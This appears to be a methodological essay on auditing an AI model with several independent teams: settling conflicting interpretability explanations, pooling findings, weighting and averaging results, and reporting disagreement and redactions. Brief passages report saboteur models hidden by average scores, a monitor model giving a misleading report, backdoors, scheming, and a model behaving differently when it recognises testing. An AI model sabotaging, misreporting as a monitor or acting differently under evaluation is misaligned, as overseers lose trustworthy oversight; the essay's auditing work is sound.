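Editing prompts can't settle every dispute. For the rearrangements, both accounts predicted the correct answer to every question, so only experiments inside the network could separate them. Similarly, Teams A and B expect the same refusal rates in the table. To see how their claims are related, the referee could replace the output of Team B's heads and check whether Team A's signal weakens. If it does, and restoring the signal also restores the refusals, the heads probably act through the signal.

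The results can then be sorted into four outcomes:

| Results | Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Components transfer in both directions and the predictions match | Same mechanism | The teams have described one finding in two ways |
| Each set of components has its own role, or one feeds the other | Different parts | The explanations can be joined |
| Each explanation holds only for its own prompts or its own measure | Different question | Both can stand, with their limits stated |
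| The explanations predict different results for the same experiment | True conflict | At least one is wrong |

A pair of reports may need more than one of these labels. The two accounts of the small network described much of the same structure, but they really conflicted over whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. There may also be no practical experiment that can tell two explanations apart. The company should then leave the conflict open and check whether it would take the same action under either one. If so, it can go ahead without knowing which is right.

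### Scoring predictions and organising a debate

The company could use predictions to score the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues scored interpretability tools this way, measuring how much each tool improved an AI agent's predictions compared with those it made from the transcript alone.

In an audit, each team's written explanation could take the place of the tool. Suppose an edit really does change the refusal rate. A predictor who has read Team A's explanation gave this a probability of 80%, and one who saw only the transcript gave it 60%. Their squared errors are

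(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Averaging these errors over a few dozen edits would show how much each explanation helps. Comparing them with the transcript-only predictor's errors matters because many edits have effects that anyone could guess. The edits should come from all the teams and the referee, and include some that make no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, since nobody can tell which change was responsible.

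A good score shows that an explanation helps predict behaviour, but the explanation may still name the wrong attention heads, because a team could identify the right property of the prompts and be wrong about the mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits as correct answers. They didn't use even their own investigators' explanations, although experiments supported them, because many were probably incomplete or partly wrong.

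A more ambitious proposal is to organise the whole comparison as a debate between rival interpretations. The two sides look for a narrower disagreement that is easier to test, run an experiment on it, and repeat with whatever they still disagree about. An interpretation gains support when it survives serious attempts to refute it, preferably with several methods, such as prompting, steering and further training. This could suit questions such as whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative), where there is no known answer to check against.

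In a debate, a determined side with enough time and computing power may find evidence for almost any interpretation, because small changes in an experiment can alter how a model behaves. The referee would need to give both sides the same budget and make them report the experiments that failed. A debate between two interpretations can also leave out a third that is better than either. The adversarial part remains largely untested. In an early trial, one team examined both interpretations even-handedly, so nobody had the job of trying to disprove the favoured one.

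The company could try a small version with little effort. Team C would design one experiment meant to refute Team A's explanation, and Team A would do the same for Team C's. If Team A's explanation passes an experiment that Team C expected it to fail, that is stronger evidence for the explanation than another success on Team A's own prompts.

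## Combining the teams' findings

After the referee has worked out which reports really conflict, the company still has to use the reports to make a decision. It can pool the lists of problems from an open search, and it can count, weight or average the verdicts or measurements from teams that judged a stated claim.

### Pooling an open search

If only one of five teams reports a backdoor, dismissing the report by majority vote would usually be a mistake. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a real problem, at least one of the five will find it 83% of the time, but three or more will find it only 16% of the time. A majority rule would therefore discard about 80% of the real problems that at least one team had found.

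The other teams' silence is only weak evidence against the backdoor. Suppose the company thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of this backdoor, and that a team would report it 30% of the time if it existed and 2% of the time if it didn't. The one report multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.02 = 15. Each silent team multiplies them by 0.70/0.98, so four silent teams together multiply them by about 0.26. The probability rises from 10% to about 30%, even though four of the five teams didn't report the backdoor.

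Trying to reproduce the finding is much more informative. If an outsider would succeed 90% of the time when the backdoor is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, success raises the probability that it is real from 30% to 89%, and failure lowers it to 4%.

The company should put every finding on one list and have someone other than the finder try to reproduce each. The checker can start by running the finder's code, which exposes mistakes in the write-up and results that came from one lucky run. They should then write new prompts and, for a claim about the model's internals, new code, since a bug in the original would otherwise produce the same result again. They should also make enough attempts to detect rare behaviours. A behaviour that appears in 5% of conversations has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 attempts, but only a 5% chance of never appearing in 60.

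Merging duplicates is hard because teams describe the same fault at different levels. One team might report that the model writes insecure code for a certain customer, and another that a feature for that customer's name affects code quality. If one change to the model removes both effects, the company can usually treat them as one problem. Merging is safer after the reproduction attempts, when the descriptions are more exact.

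### What an average can hide

Summaries and average scores can lose a finding as easily as a vote can. In the audit test by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor scored and summarised each test conversation, then wrote an overall report and averaged the scores for each model. The assessments of single conversations almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But for two of the three saboteurs, the overall report did not identify the model as a saboteur, and the average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. A human auditor recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

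This is unsurprising because the audit used about 2,100 conversations. If ten conversations in a set that size score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 10 × 7/2,100, or about 0.03 points. Many of the other conversations also showed milder, erratic misbehaviour, which Treutlein and colleagues think may have obscured the sabotage. They note that the averages would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released model.

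Some of the extreme examples that auditors read are false leads. The human auditor also found a conversation in which a harmless model, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly misleading report. The auditor looked for more clear sabotage by the two harmless models, could not substantiate any, and put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

The same thing can happen when a company averages its teams' ratings. If five teams rate a model's risk at 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1 out of 10, the average is a reassuring 2.6. Somebody should read the evidence behind the 9 before anyone calculates the average. If an AI agent merges the reports, a person should also read each team's most serious findings in the original reports.

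### Estimating what every team missed

The overlap between the teams' lists gives a rough idea of how many problems remain undiscovered. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of the next catch already have marks. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) applies the method to two people's separate inspections of the same software.

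Say Team A finds 12 confirmed problems and Team B finds 10, with 6 in common. Team A found 6 of Team B's 10 problems, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the problems, its 12 are 60% of the total, which is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

The teams already know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 problems, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that finding a problem is no easier for Team B when Team A has found it too. A table shows what happens when that is false:

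| | Team B found | Team B missed |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found | 6 | 6 |
| Team A missed | 4 | *x* |

The odds ratio for the table is 6*x* / (6 × 4). If the teams are independent, it equals 1 and *x* is 4. If they share tools and tend to find the same problems, the ratio is higher. With a ratio of 3, *x* would be 12 and the total 28. The ratio can't be calculated from the lists because it depends on *x*, which is unknown.

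Differences in how hard problems are to find lower the estimate even if the teams never influence each other. Suppose a model has 10 easy problems, which each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 11 problems, and they have 8.3 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula puts the total at 11 × 11/8.3, or about 15. The teams have already found about 14 between them, so the estimate implies that only one problem is left, but there are about 16.

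Other errors push the estimate up. If one team studies internals and the other only prompts, they may find different kinds of problem, so their findings overlap little. With two problems in common instead of six, the estimated total would be 60. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two teams rarely raise the same one, and so do unrecognised duplicates. Only confirmed findings, with duplicates merged, should therefore go into the formula.

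The numbers in an audit are also small. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result:

(13 × 11 / 7) − 1 ≈ 19.4.

Its standard error here is about 3, even if all the assumptions hold. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations of two-person code inspections, Chapman's version was the best guide to whether a second inspection was necessary. It also led to better decisions than never doing a second inspection, which they describe as the usual practice.

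Tests on real inspections were less encouraging. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared several estimators using inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of known problems and adds

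(*k* − 1) / *k* × the number that exactly one team found,

where *k* is the number of teams. In the example with 30 problems, it gives about 16 with two teams and 23 with five, so it improves with more teams but remains too low.

Most audits will have only two or three teams, so a small estimate is a poor reason to stop searching, although a large one is a reason to continue. In the extreme case, two teams each find the same single problem and the basic formula gives a total of 1 × 1/1 = 1, but the company would be unwise to conclude that it has found everything. The company could also ask each team to estimate how much it missed. Briand and colleagues warn against relying on such judgements alone, but they cite an earlier study in which software inspectors' estimates of how much they had found had a median error of zero.

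### Voting on a stated claim

A majority vote makes more sense when every team has tested the same claim. If each team independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of three teams is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But adding teams makes the majority less likely to be right when the question misleads most of them. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time. Adding teams also helps less when they share errors, because they then amount to fewer independent teams.

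Votes also hide how strong each team's evidence was, as the brain maps in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* showed. The company should therefore ask each team for a measurement or a probability along with its yes or no.

A vote can also produce contradictory answers when a claim has several parts. Suppose the company asks about the internal signal that Team A found. Team A says that it represents being tested and causes the extra refusals. Team B agrees that it represents being tested, but finds that changing it barely affects refusals. Team C finds that changing it does affect refusals, but thinks it represents formal wording. Each part of Team A's claim would pass by two votes to one, but the whole claim would fail by two votes to one because only Team A accepts both parts.

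| | The signal represents being tested | The signal causes the change in refusals | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team B | Yes | No | No |
| Team C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each team is consistent, but most teams accept each statement and most teams reject the two combined. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The company could cite the same three reports to announce either that the model refuses because it represents being tested or that most teams reject this explanation.

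If each team has a 70% chance of judging each part correctly, and all the judgements are independent, voting on the parts misses fewer true explanations than voting on the whole but accepts more false ones. When both parts are true, voting on the parts accepts the explanation 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the whole. When only one part is true, the rates of wrongly accepting the explanation are 17% and 11%.

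It is better to avoid the vote on any part that an experiment can settle, such as whether changing the signal affects refusals.

### Weighting teams by their record

The company may want to give more weight to the answers of the more reliable teams. Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for weighting experts' answers, which Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

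An expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have one true value fall outside the ranges on average. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, and the chance of four or more is 1%. The full score also checks how the true values fall around the medians. A separate score rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

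Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method. All the experts were established in their fields, but only about a quarter had an accuracy score above 0.05. The weighted combinations beat equal averages in 26 of the 33 studies on calibration questions that had not been used to set the weights. This is good evidence for weighting, although Cooke was evaluating his own method and nobody had the answers to the real questions in those studies. Letting experts rate one another is not a good substitute, because the ratings reflected experience and publications more than performance.

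In an audit, the referee could draw the calibration questions from control models. For example, a referee who knows that removing a certain component lowers a control model's refusal rate by 18 percentage points could ask each team to estimate the effect. One control model could provide several such questions, which would take less work than building a new model for each.

Questions from similar models provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied calibration questions whose answers share a cause, such as questions about the same economic indicator in several regions. One unusual event can make an expert get many of these questions wrong. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent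 ones. In simulations, the standard method gave up to 68% of well-calibrated experts a score below 0.05, when only 5% should have scored that low.

Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the questions can never be worth more than about 15 independent ones, however many there are. A dozen control models with behaviours planted by the same training method would probably have this problem. A team whose tools don't work on behaviours planted that way could fail all twelve for that one reason and lose its influence on a question where its tools work well.

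Weighting may also defeat the purpose of hiring several teams. In 13 of the 33 studies Colson and Cooke reviewed, the version of the method they mostly used gave one expert all the weight. That may produce the best forecast, but a company that did the same would be relying on one team.

AI agents are easier to calibrate because they can answer hundreds of questions cheaply. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's method to language models answering multiple-choice questions. Each model's weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers on the calibration questions.

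This rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose one agent gives the correct answer a probability of 80% on all five calibration questions, and another gives it 95% on four and 1% on the fifth. Their geometric means are 0.80 and 0.38, so the first agent gets about two-thirds of the weight.

With three strong models, weighting made little difference. On the easier of two benchmarks, a majority vote was right 94.2% of the time and the weighted combination 94.0%. With seven models of mixed quality, the weighted combination was right 87.8% of the time on the harder benchmark, compared with 84.2% for the majority vote. But the best single model scored 88.0%, so weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering accuracy.

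The gain was largest when most of the panel was unreliable. Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial members that were confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the majority vote was right 72% of the time and the weighted combination 89%. They warn that the weights may not carry over if the calibration questions differ from the real ones. This is a serious problem for an audit, because the controls mostly have planted behaviours while the company wants to explain a natural one.

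With two or three human teams and a handful of controls, it is safer to weight the teams' answers equally. The controls can still show that a team's method fails badly, and the company should then find out why before using that team's answer. Unequal weights are more practical with dozens of AI agents and varied controls.

### Averaging measured effects

If the teams have measured the same effect, the company can average the measurements. A random-effects average separates each team's sampling error from real differences between teams. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a guide from an organisation that reviews medical evidence, writes each result as

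*yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ*.

In an audit, *yᵢ* would be team *i*'s estimate and *μ* the average effect across the teams' methods. The term *uᵢ* is the difference that comes from team *i*'s choices, and *εᵢ* is sampling error. If the *uᵢ* have variance *τ²* and the sampling error has variance *vᵢ*, the combined estimate is

*μ̂* = Σ *wᵢyᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 / (*vᵢ* + *τ²*).

Suppose three teams measure how far refusals fall when they replace the output of the same heads, each on its own sample of prompts. They get 22, 14 and 6 percentage points, each with a standard error of 3. The average is 14, but the standard deviation of the three results is 8, much more than sampling error would produce. The variance between teams is therefore about

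*τ²* = 8² − 3² = 55.

The standard error of the average is 8/√3, or 4.6 points. If the company had ignored the differences between teams, it would have calculated 3/√3, or 1.7 points.

Including *τ²* also stops one team from dominating the combined result just because it ran more prompts. Without it, a team with a standard error of 1 would count 36 times as much as a team with a standard error of 6. With *τ²* at 55, it counts 1.6 times as much. In a worked example from Cochrane with five studies of hospital rehabilitation, the same adjustment reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from 4.4 to 3.2.

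The usual calculation assumes that each result comes from separate data. As Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, point out, combining results from many analysts is harder because they all use one dataset. They propose a weighted-likelihood method for this case. If the three teams had all used the same prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts would move their results together, and averaging would not cancel it. Assuming that they shared all their sampling error, the standard error would be

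√(8²/3 + 3²) ≈ 5.5 points.

Even a correct average may be a poor guide to what another team would find. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend prediction intervals for showing how much results vary between teams. If ten teams with separate prompts had produced the same average and spread, the 95% prediction interval would run from about −4 to 32 points. Another reasonable method could therefore show no effect, although the average would clearly be above zero. With only three teams, the spread is highly uncertain. A standard deviation of 8 from three results is compatible with a true value from about 4 to 50, so the average adds little to the three separate numbers.

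Effects are comparable enough to average if the teams changed the same thing in the model, scored refusals by the same rules and drew their prompts from the same population. Replacing the output of eleven heads and rewriting a prompt are different interventions, even if both results are reported in percentage points. The company should also look at the individual results before averaging them. In the experiment with 150 AI agents, the midpoint between the typical trends for trading volume in dollars and in shares is a rise of about 0.8% a year, which describes neither measure.

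### Choosing the rule in advance

Aczel and colleagues warn against "blanket rules" for combining results from different analyses. They argue that whether a result is robust enough depends on what people need to know and how precise the answer has to be. Their own figures support this. Far more of the published claims passed when only a majority of reanalysts had to agree than when all of them did, and no calculation on the reanalyses could show which threshold was right.

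But a company that waits for the reports before choosing a rule can pick the one that gives the answer it wants. It can avoid both problems by choosing a rule for the particular decision beforehand, according to the cost of each kind of error. Suppose each of five teams independently accepts a true claim 70% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The number of teams that must agree then determines how often the company makes each mistake:

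| Teams that must accept the claim | True claims missed | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 67% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.03% |

If the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and missing a true claim is as harmful as accepting a false one, requiring three teams gives the lowest expected harm. If missing a true claim is ten times as harmful, two teams should be enough. If accepting a false claim is ten times as harmful, the company should require four. Requiring unanimity is not the best rule in any of the three cases, because it misses so many true claims.

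The harm from accepting a false claim depends on what the company will do next. A false claim that a mechanism makes the model help with fraud does little harm if accepting it only leads to another week of tests. But if the company will remove other protections once it accepts that a safeguard works, being wrong could do serious harm. The same five reports could therefore justify acting on the first claim but not the second.

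When the teams give probabilities instead of votes, the company can combine them and act if the result is higher than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The company should also decide in advance how to weight the teams' probabilities when combining them.

Before the reports arrive, the company with the puzzling refusals could commit in writing to investigating any problem that an outsider reproduces, however many teams missed it. For the cause of the refusals, it could require agreement from two of three teams on each part of an explanation, and average measurements only if the teams used the same intervention and prompts. It should also state who can exclude a report for a proven error. If an unexpected problem, such as a bug in code that two teams shared, makes these rules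 unsuitable, the company can depart from them, but it should first calculate the result they would have given.

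## Reporting the disagreement

The company then has to explain the sealed reports, the referee's tests and the combined answer to people who may read only a page or two. If the summary gives only the combined answer, these readers will learn little more than they would have from a single team.

### What a decision-maker needs

The report should start with each team's sealed conclusion in the team's own words, then give any later revision and the reason for it. Readers need both, because the revised conclusions may be more accurate but no longer show how far separate analysts agreed.

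Readers also need to know which choices divided the teams and what answer each choice gives. METR did something similar when it assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who saw only the interval would have thought a figure as low as 1.1 very unlikely.

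The report should separately list findings made by only one team, with the result of each attempt to reproduce them. It should also put each team's results on the control models next to that team's conclusion, so that readers can see whether a dissenting team also raised false alarms about clean models.

Whatever no team examined is the easiest thing to leave out of the report, because no team is responsible for it. The referee can find these gaps by comparing the original question with the teams' logs. If all five teams tested the model only in English, their failure to find a backdoor is weak evidence about how the model behaves in Portuguese.

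### Short reports and a survey

*Introducing the Journal of Robustness Reports* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that would keep each team's account short. Each reanalysis of a published finding gets 500 words and one table or figure, with the code and data in a public repository. The journal waits for at least two independent reports before publishing any, and their results don't affect whether it accepts them. It may also invite the original authors to reply. The editors tried the format on an experiment about whether people prefer a Belgian mineral water to Amsterdam tap water. Although the design was simple, both reanalyses gave a different perspective on the data.

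An audit could copy most of this format, including a reply from the developer printed beside the teams' reports. But *Risk of bias in robustness reports* criticises a closely related proposal for not distinguishing analyses planned before seeing the data from those planned afterwards. Analysts who plan afterwards can report only the analyses that support their view, even unintentionally. Sealing the first reports doesn't prevent this, because a team can try ten circuits and seal only the one it likes best. Each team should therefore state how many analyses it ran.

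A one-line conclusion also doesn't show how strongly the team believes it. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2024) worked with 37 experts to write 18 questions for analyst teams. Eight are about the evidence, such as whether the results suggest a plausible alternative explanation, and ten are about weaknesses in the study's methods. Teams answer on a four-point scale after submitting their conclusions but before seeing anyone else's.

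They tried an early version of the survey on a project in which 117 of 120 teams had found that religious people report higher well-being. The 42 teams that replied mostly believed the result, but those that had checked subgroups were more doubtful that it held across them. The project's leaders had not addressed those doubts. Only about a third of the teams replied, and they did so a year after the project ended, so this is only an illustration of what the survey can show.

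The question about alternative explanations is probably the most useful one for the company. If Team A names test recognition but also considers another cause plausible, its vote is weaker evidence for test recognition than it looks. Many of the questions about methods would need rewriting, because they cover details such as the age and income of human participants. Sarafoglou and colleagues also recommend asking teams beforehand how plausible they find the hypothesis. In a blinded audit, that question would reveal the developer's explanation, so the company should instead ask each team what cause it expects to find.

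### Stating the assumptions

A claim about what causes a behaviour depends on assumptions that a good test score doesn't establish. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers say whether they are making a causal claim, name the method that supports it and number its assumptions. They also propose that researchers test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what result would count against it.

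Team B, for instance, assumes in its patching experiment that copying in its heads' output doesn't activate a route to refusal the model doesn't normally use. If it does, the heads could increase refusals in the experiment without being the usual cause.

Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in their larger sample had a section on such assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one. A smaller check that included the main text found none in ten papers, but one person coded them and the sample was not random. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. The two coders of the larger sample agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper had disclosed its assumptions, which is a good reason to give assumptions a fixed heading in every team's report.

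Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication, on a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms. This would suit an audit in which three teams rely on the same sparse autoencoder. If someone later found a fault in the autoencoder, a record of what each claim depends on would show which conclusions to recheck. The proposal is largely untested, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

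### A specimen for five teams

Suppose the company had hired five teams to explain the gap in refusals and given each of them four control models:

| Team | Sealed conclusion | After reading the other reports | Controls judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads that respond to placeholder names | No change | 4 of 4 |
| B | Heads that respond to placeholder names | No change | 3 of 4 |
| C | Heads that respond to formal wording | No change | 4 of 4 |
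| D | Heads that respond to placeholder names | No change | 3 of 4 |
| E | Inconclusive | Agrees with A, B and D after fixing an error in its code | 2 of 4 |

The modal share (the fraction giving the most common answer) of the sealed conclusions is 3/5 = 0.6. The flip rate (the chance that two randomly chosen teams differ) is

1 − (3 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 1 − 6/20 = 0.7.

These figures count Team E's "inconclusive" as an answer. If the company leaves Team E out, the modal share rises to 0.75 and the flip rate falls to 0.5. If it uses the revised conclusions instead, the figures become 0.8 and 0.4. All three calculations are correct, so the company has to state in the report which conclusions it counted. The sealed conclusions, with Team E included, are the best measure of independent agreement.

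Results from five teams are very weak evidence of what other teams would find. If three of the five favour an explanation, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of competent teams that would favour it runs from 15% to 95%. Even that interval assumes the five are a random sample of competent teams, which they rarely are. An explanation that one in five competent teams would favour has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of appearing in none of the five reports. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their study of 100 claims.

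The company could summarise the audit like this:

Three of the five teams, working separately, concluded that the extra refusals come from attention heads that respond to placeholder names. A fourth team attributed them to heads that respond to formal wording. The fifth was undecided at first, but agreed with the majority after correcting an error in its code. The first three teams all used the same published sparse autoencoder, so their agreement may partly result from that choice of tool. Team D also found that the model helps with this fraud far more often when the request is in Portuguese, and an outsider reproduced the result. No team tested conversations longer than one message. Placeholder names are the leading explanation, but the teams have not ruled out formal wording.

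This summary lets the company start fixing the problem in Portuguese while the cause of the original gap remains open.

### Mahale's protocol for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a stricter procedure for anyone who submits an interpretability claim as evidence:

1. Declare every analysis choice that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish a fixed program that turns each circuit into a claim, and don't use a language model for this.
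3. Run the analyses and calculate the modal share and flip rate.
4. Accept the claim at tolerance *α* if the modal share is at least 1 − *α*.
5. Report both figures, the proportion of analyses under each setting that produced no claim, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

Mahale used tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The modal share of 41% in the GPT-2 grid fails all three. A much vaguer kind of statement, with only two possible versions, reached 73%, still below the lowest requirement.

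The procedure's main advantage is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which metric or replacement method is right. But the person filing the claim chooses the options, and that choice can change the result. In Mahale's results, circuits of 5,000 or more edges all gave the same claim, so someone who could justify considering only those circuits would report a modal share of 100%. Random circuits that large also all gave a single claim, so a filing could pass without containing any information about the model. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge whether the list of options is fair, which brings back some of the decisions the protocol was meant to avoid. Even a fair list wouldn't expose a mistake that all the analyses share.

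The protocol also requires disclosure of failed analyses but doesn't count them against the claim. The most common claim in Mahale's grid came from 3,107 analyses, which is 41% of those that produced a claim but only 20% of all 15,840. Another easily fixed gap is that the rule, as written, checks the share of the most common claim, even if someone is filing a different one. If 95% of analyses pointed to early layers, a claim about late layers would also pass.

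The tolerance rule works poorly with a handful of human teams. The sealed conclusions in the specimen fail at every tolerance, while the revised ones just pass at 0.20. Unanimity among five teams would pass at all three tolerances, but it would show with 95% confidence only that more than about 55% of competent teams agree (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that more than 80% agree would take 14 unanimous teams, and showing that more than 95% agree would take 59. The rule suits a multiverse analysis much better, because such an analysis can include thousands of combinations.

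Mahale presents the protocol as a way to judge evidence under the EU AI Act, but the Act doesn't require circuit analysis. Article 11 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up technical documentation before putting a system on the market and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers, the organisations using the system, interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision.

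None of these provisions sets a limit on disagreement between analysts. They also cover only high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on how people use the system, so the company's chat model may fall outside it. But if a provider offers a circuit as evidence of how its system works, an authority could reasonably ask how many other defensible analyses support it.

### Redaction, delay and selective publication

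A developer can hide disagreement by withholding some reports, even if it publishes the rest unchanged. If it withheld Team C's report because it mentioned confidential training data, the public would see three of four teams agreeing. If it also left out Team E's report for being inconclusive, the result would look unanimous.

The effect can be worse in an open search. Suppose a model has a serious problem and each of five teams independently has a 70% chance of finding it. At least one team will miss it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so a developer that can choose which report to publish will usually have a reassuring one.

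Anthropic's agreement with METR gives some protection against this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. METR did publish a disagreement. It accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

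Readers can better judge how much of a report they can check when its writers are allowed to describe the redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, for its separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, in its risk report on several companies earlier in 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

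A developer can also leave out doubts when it writes a public version of its own findings. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out that last possibility.

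OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". When Transluce announced its pilot, it described what it expected to publish, so readers can later check whether anything is missing. NPR reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz also thinks it falls short of that promise, though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. Goodfire's findings about models' internals are mainly for OpenAI's own use and may be the hardest for outsiders to compare with anyone else's.

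A company can be justified in delaying a report, for example to fix a security flaw before criminals learn about it. But the delay misleads readers if four reports appear before a model's release and the only dissenting one appears two months later. The company could avoid this by publishing all the reports on the same day, or by stating in the first publication how many are still to come.

It should also publish the list of teams and their questions before the work starts, so that nobody can quietly drop a report. Each team's one-sentence conclusion should stay public unless the referee agrees that the sentence itself would cause harm. If the company had to remove the training details from Team C's report, readers would still see a note such as "Team C attributes the extra refusals to formal wording. The company has removed evidence important to this conclusion."
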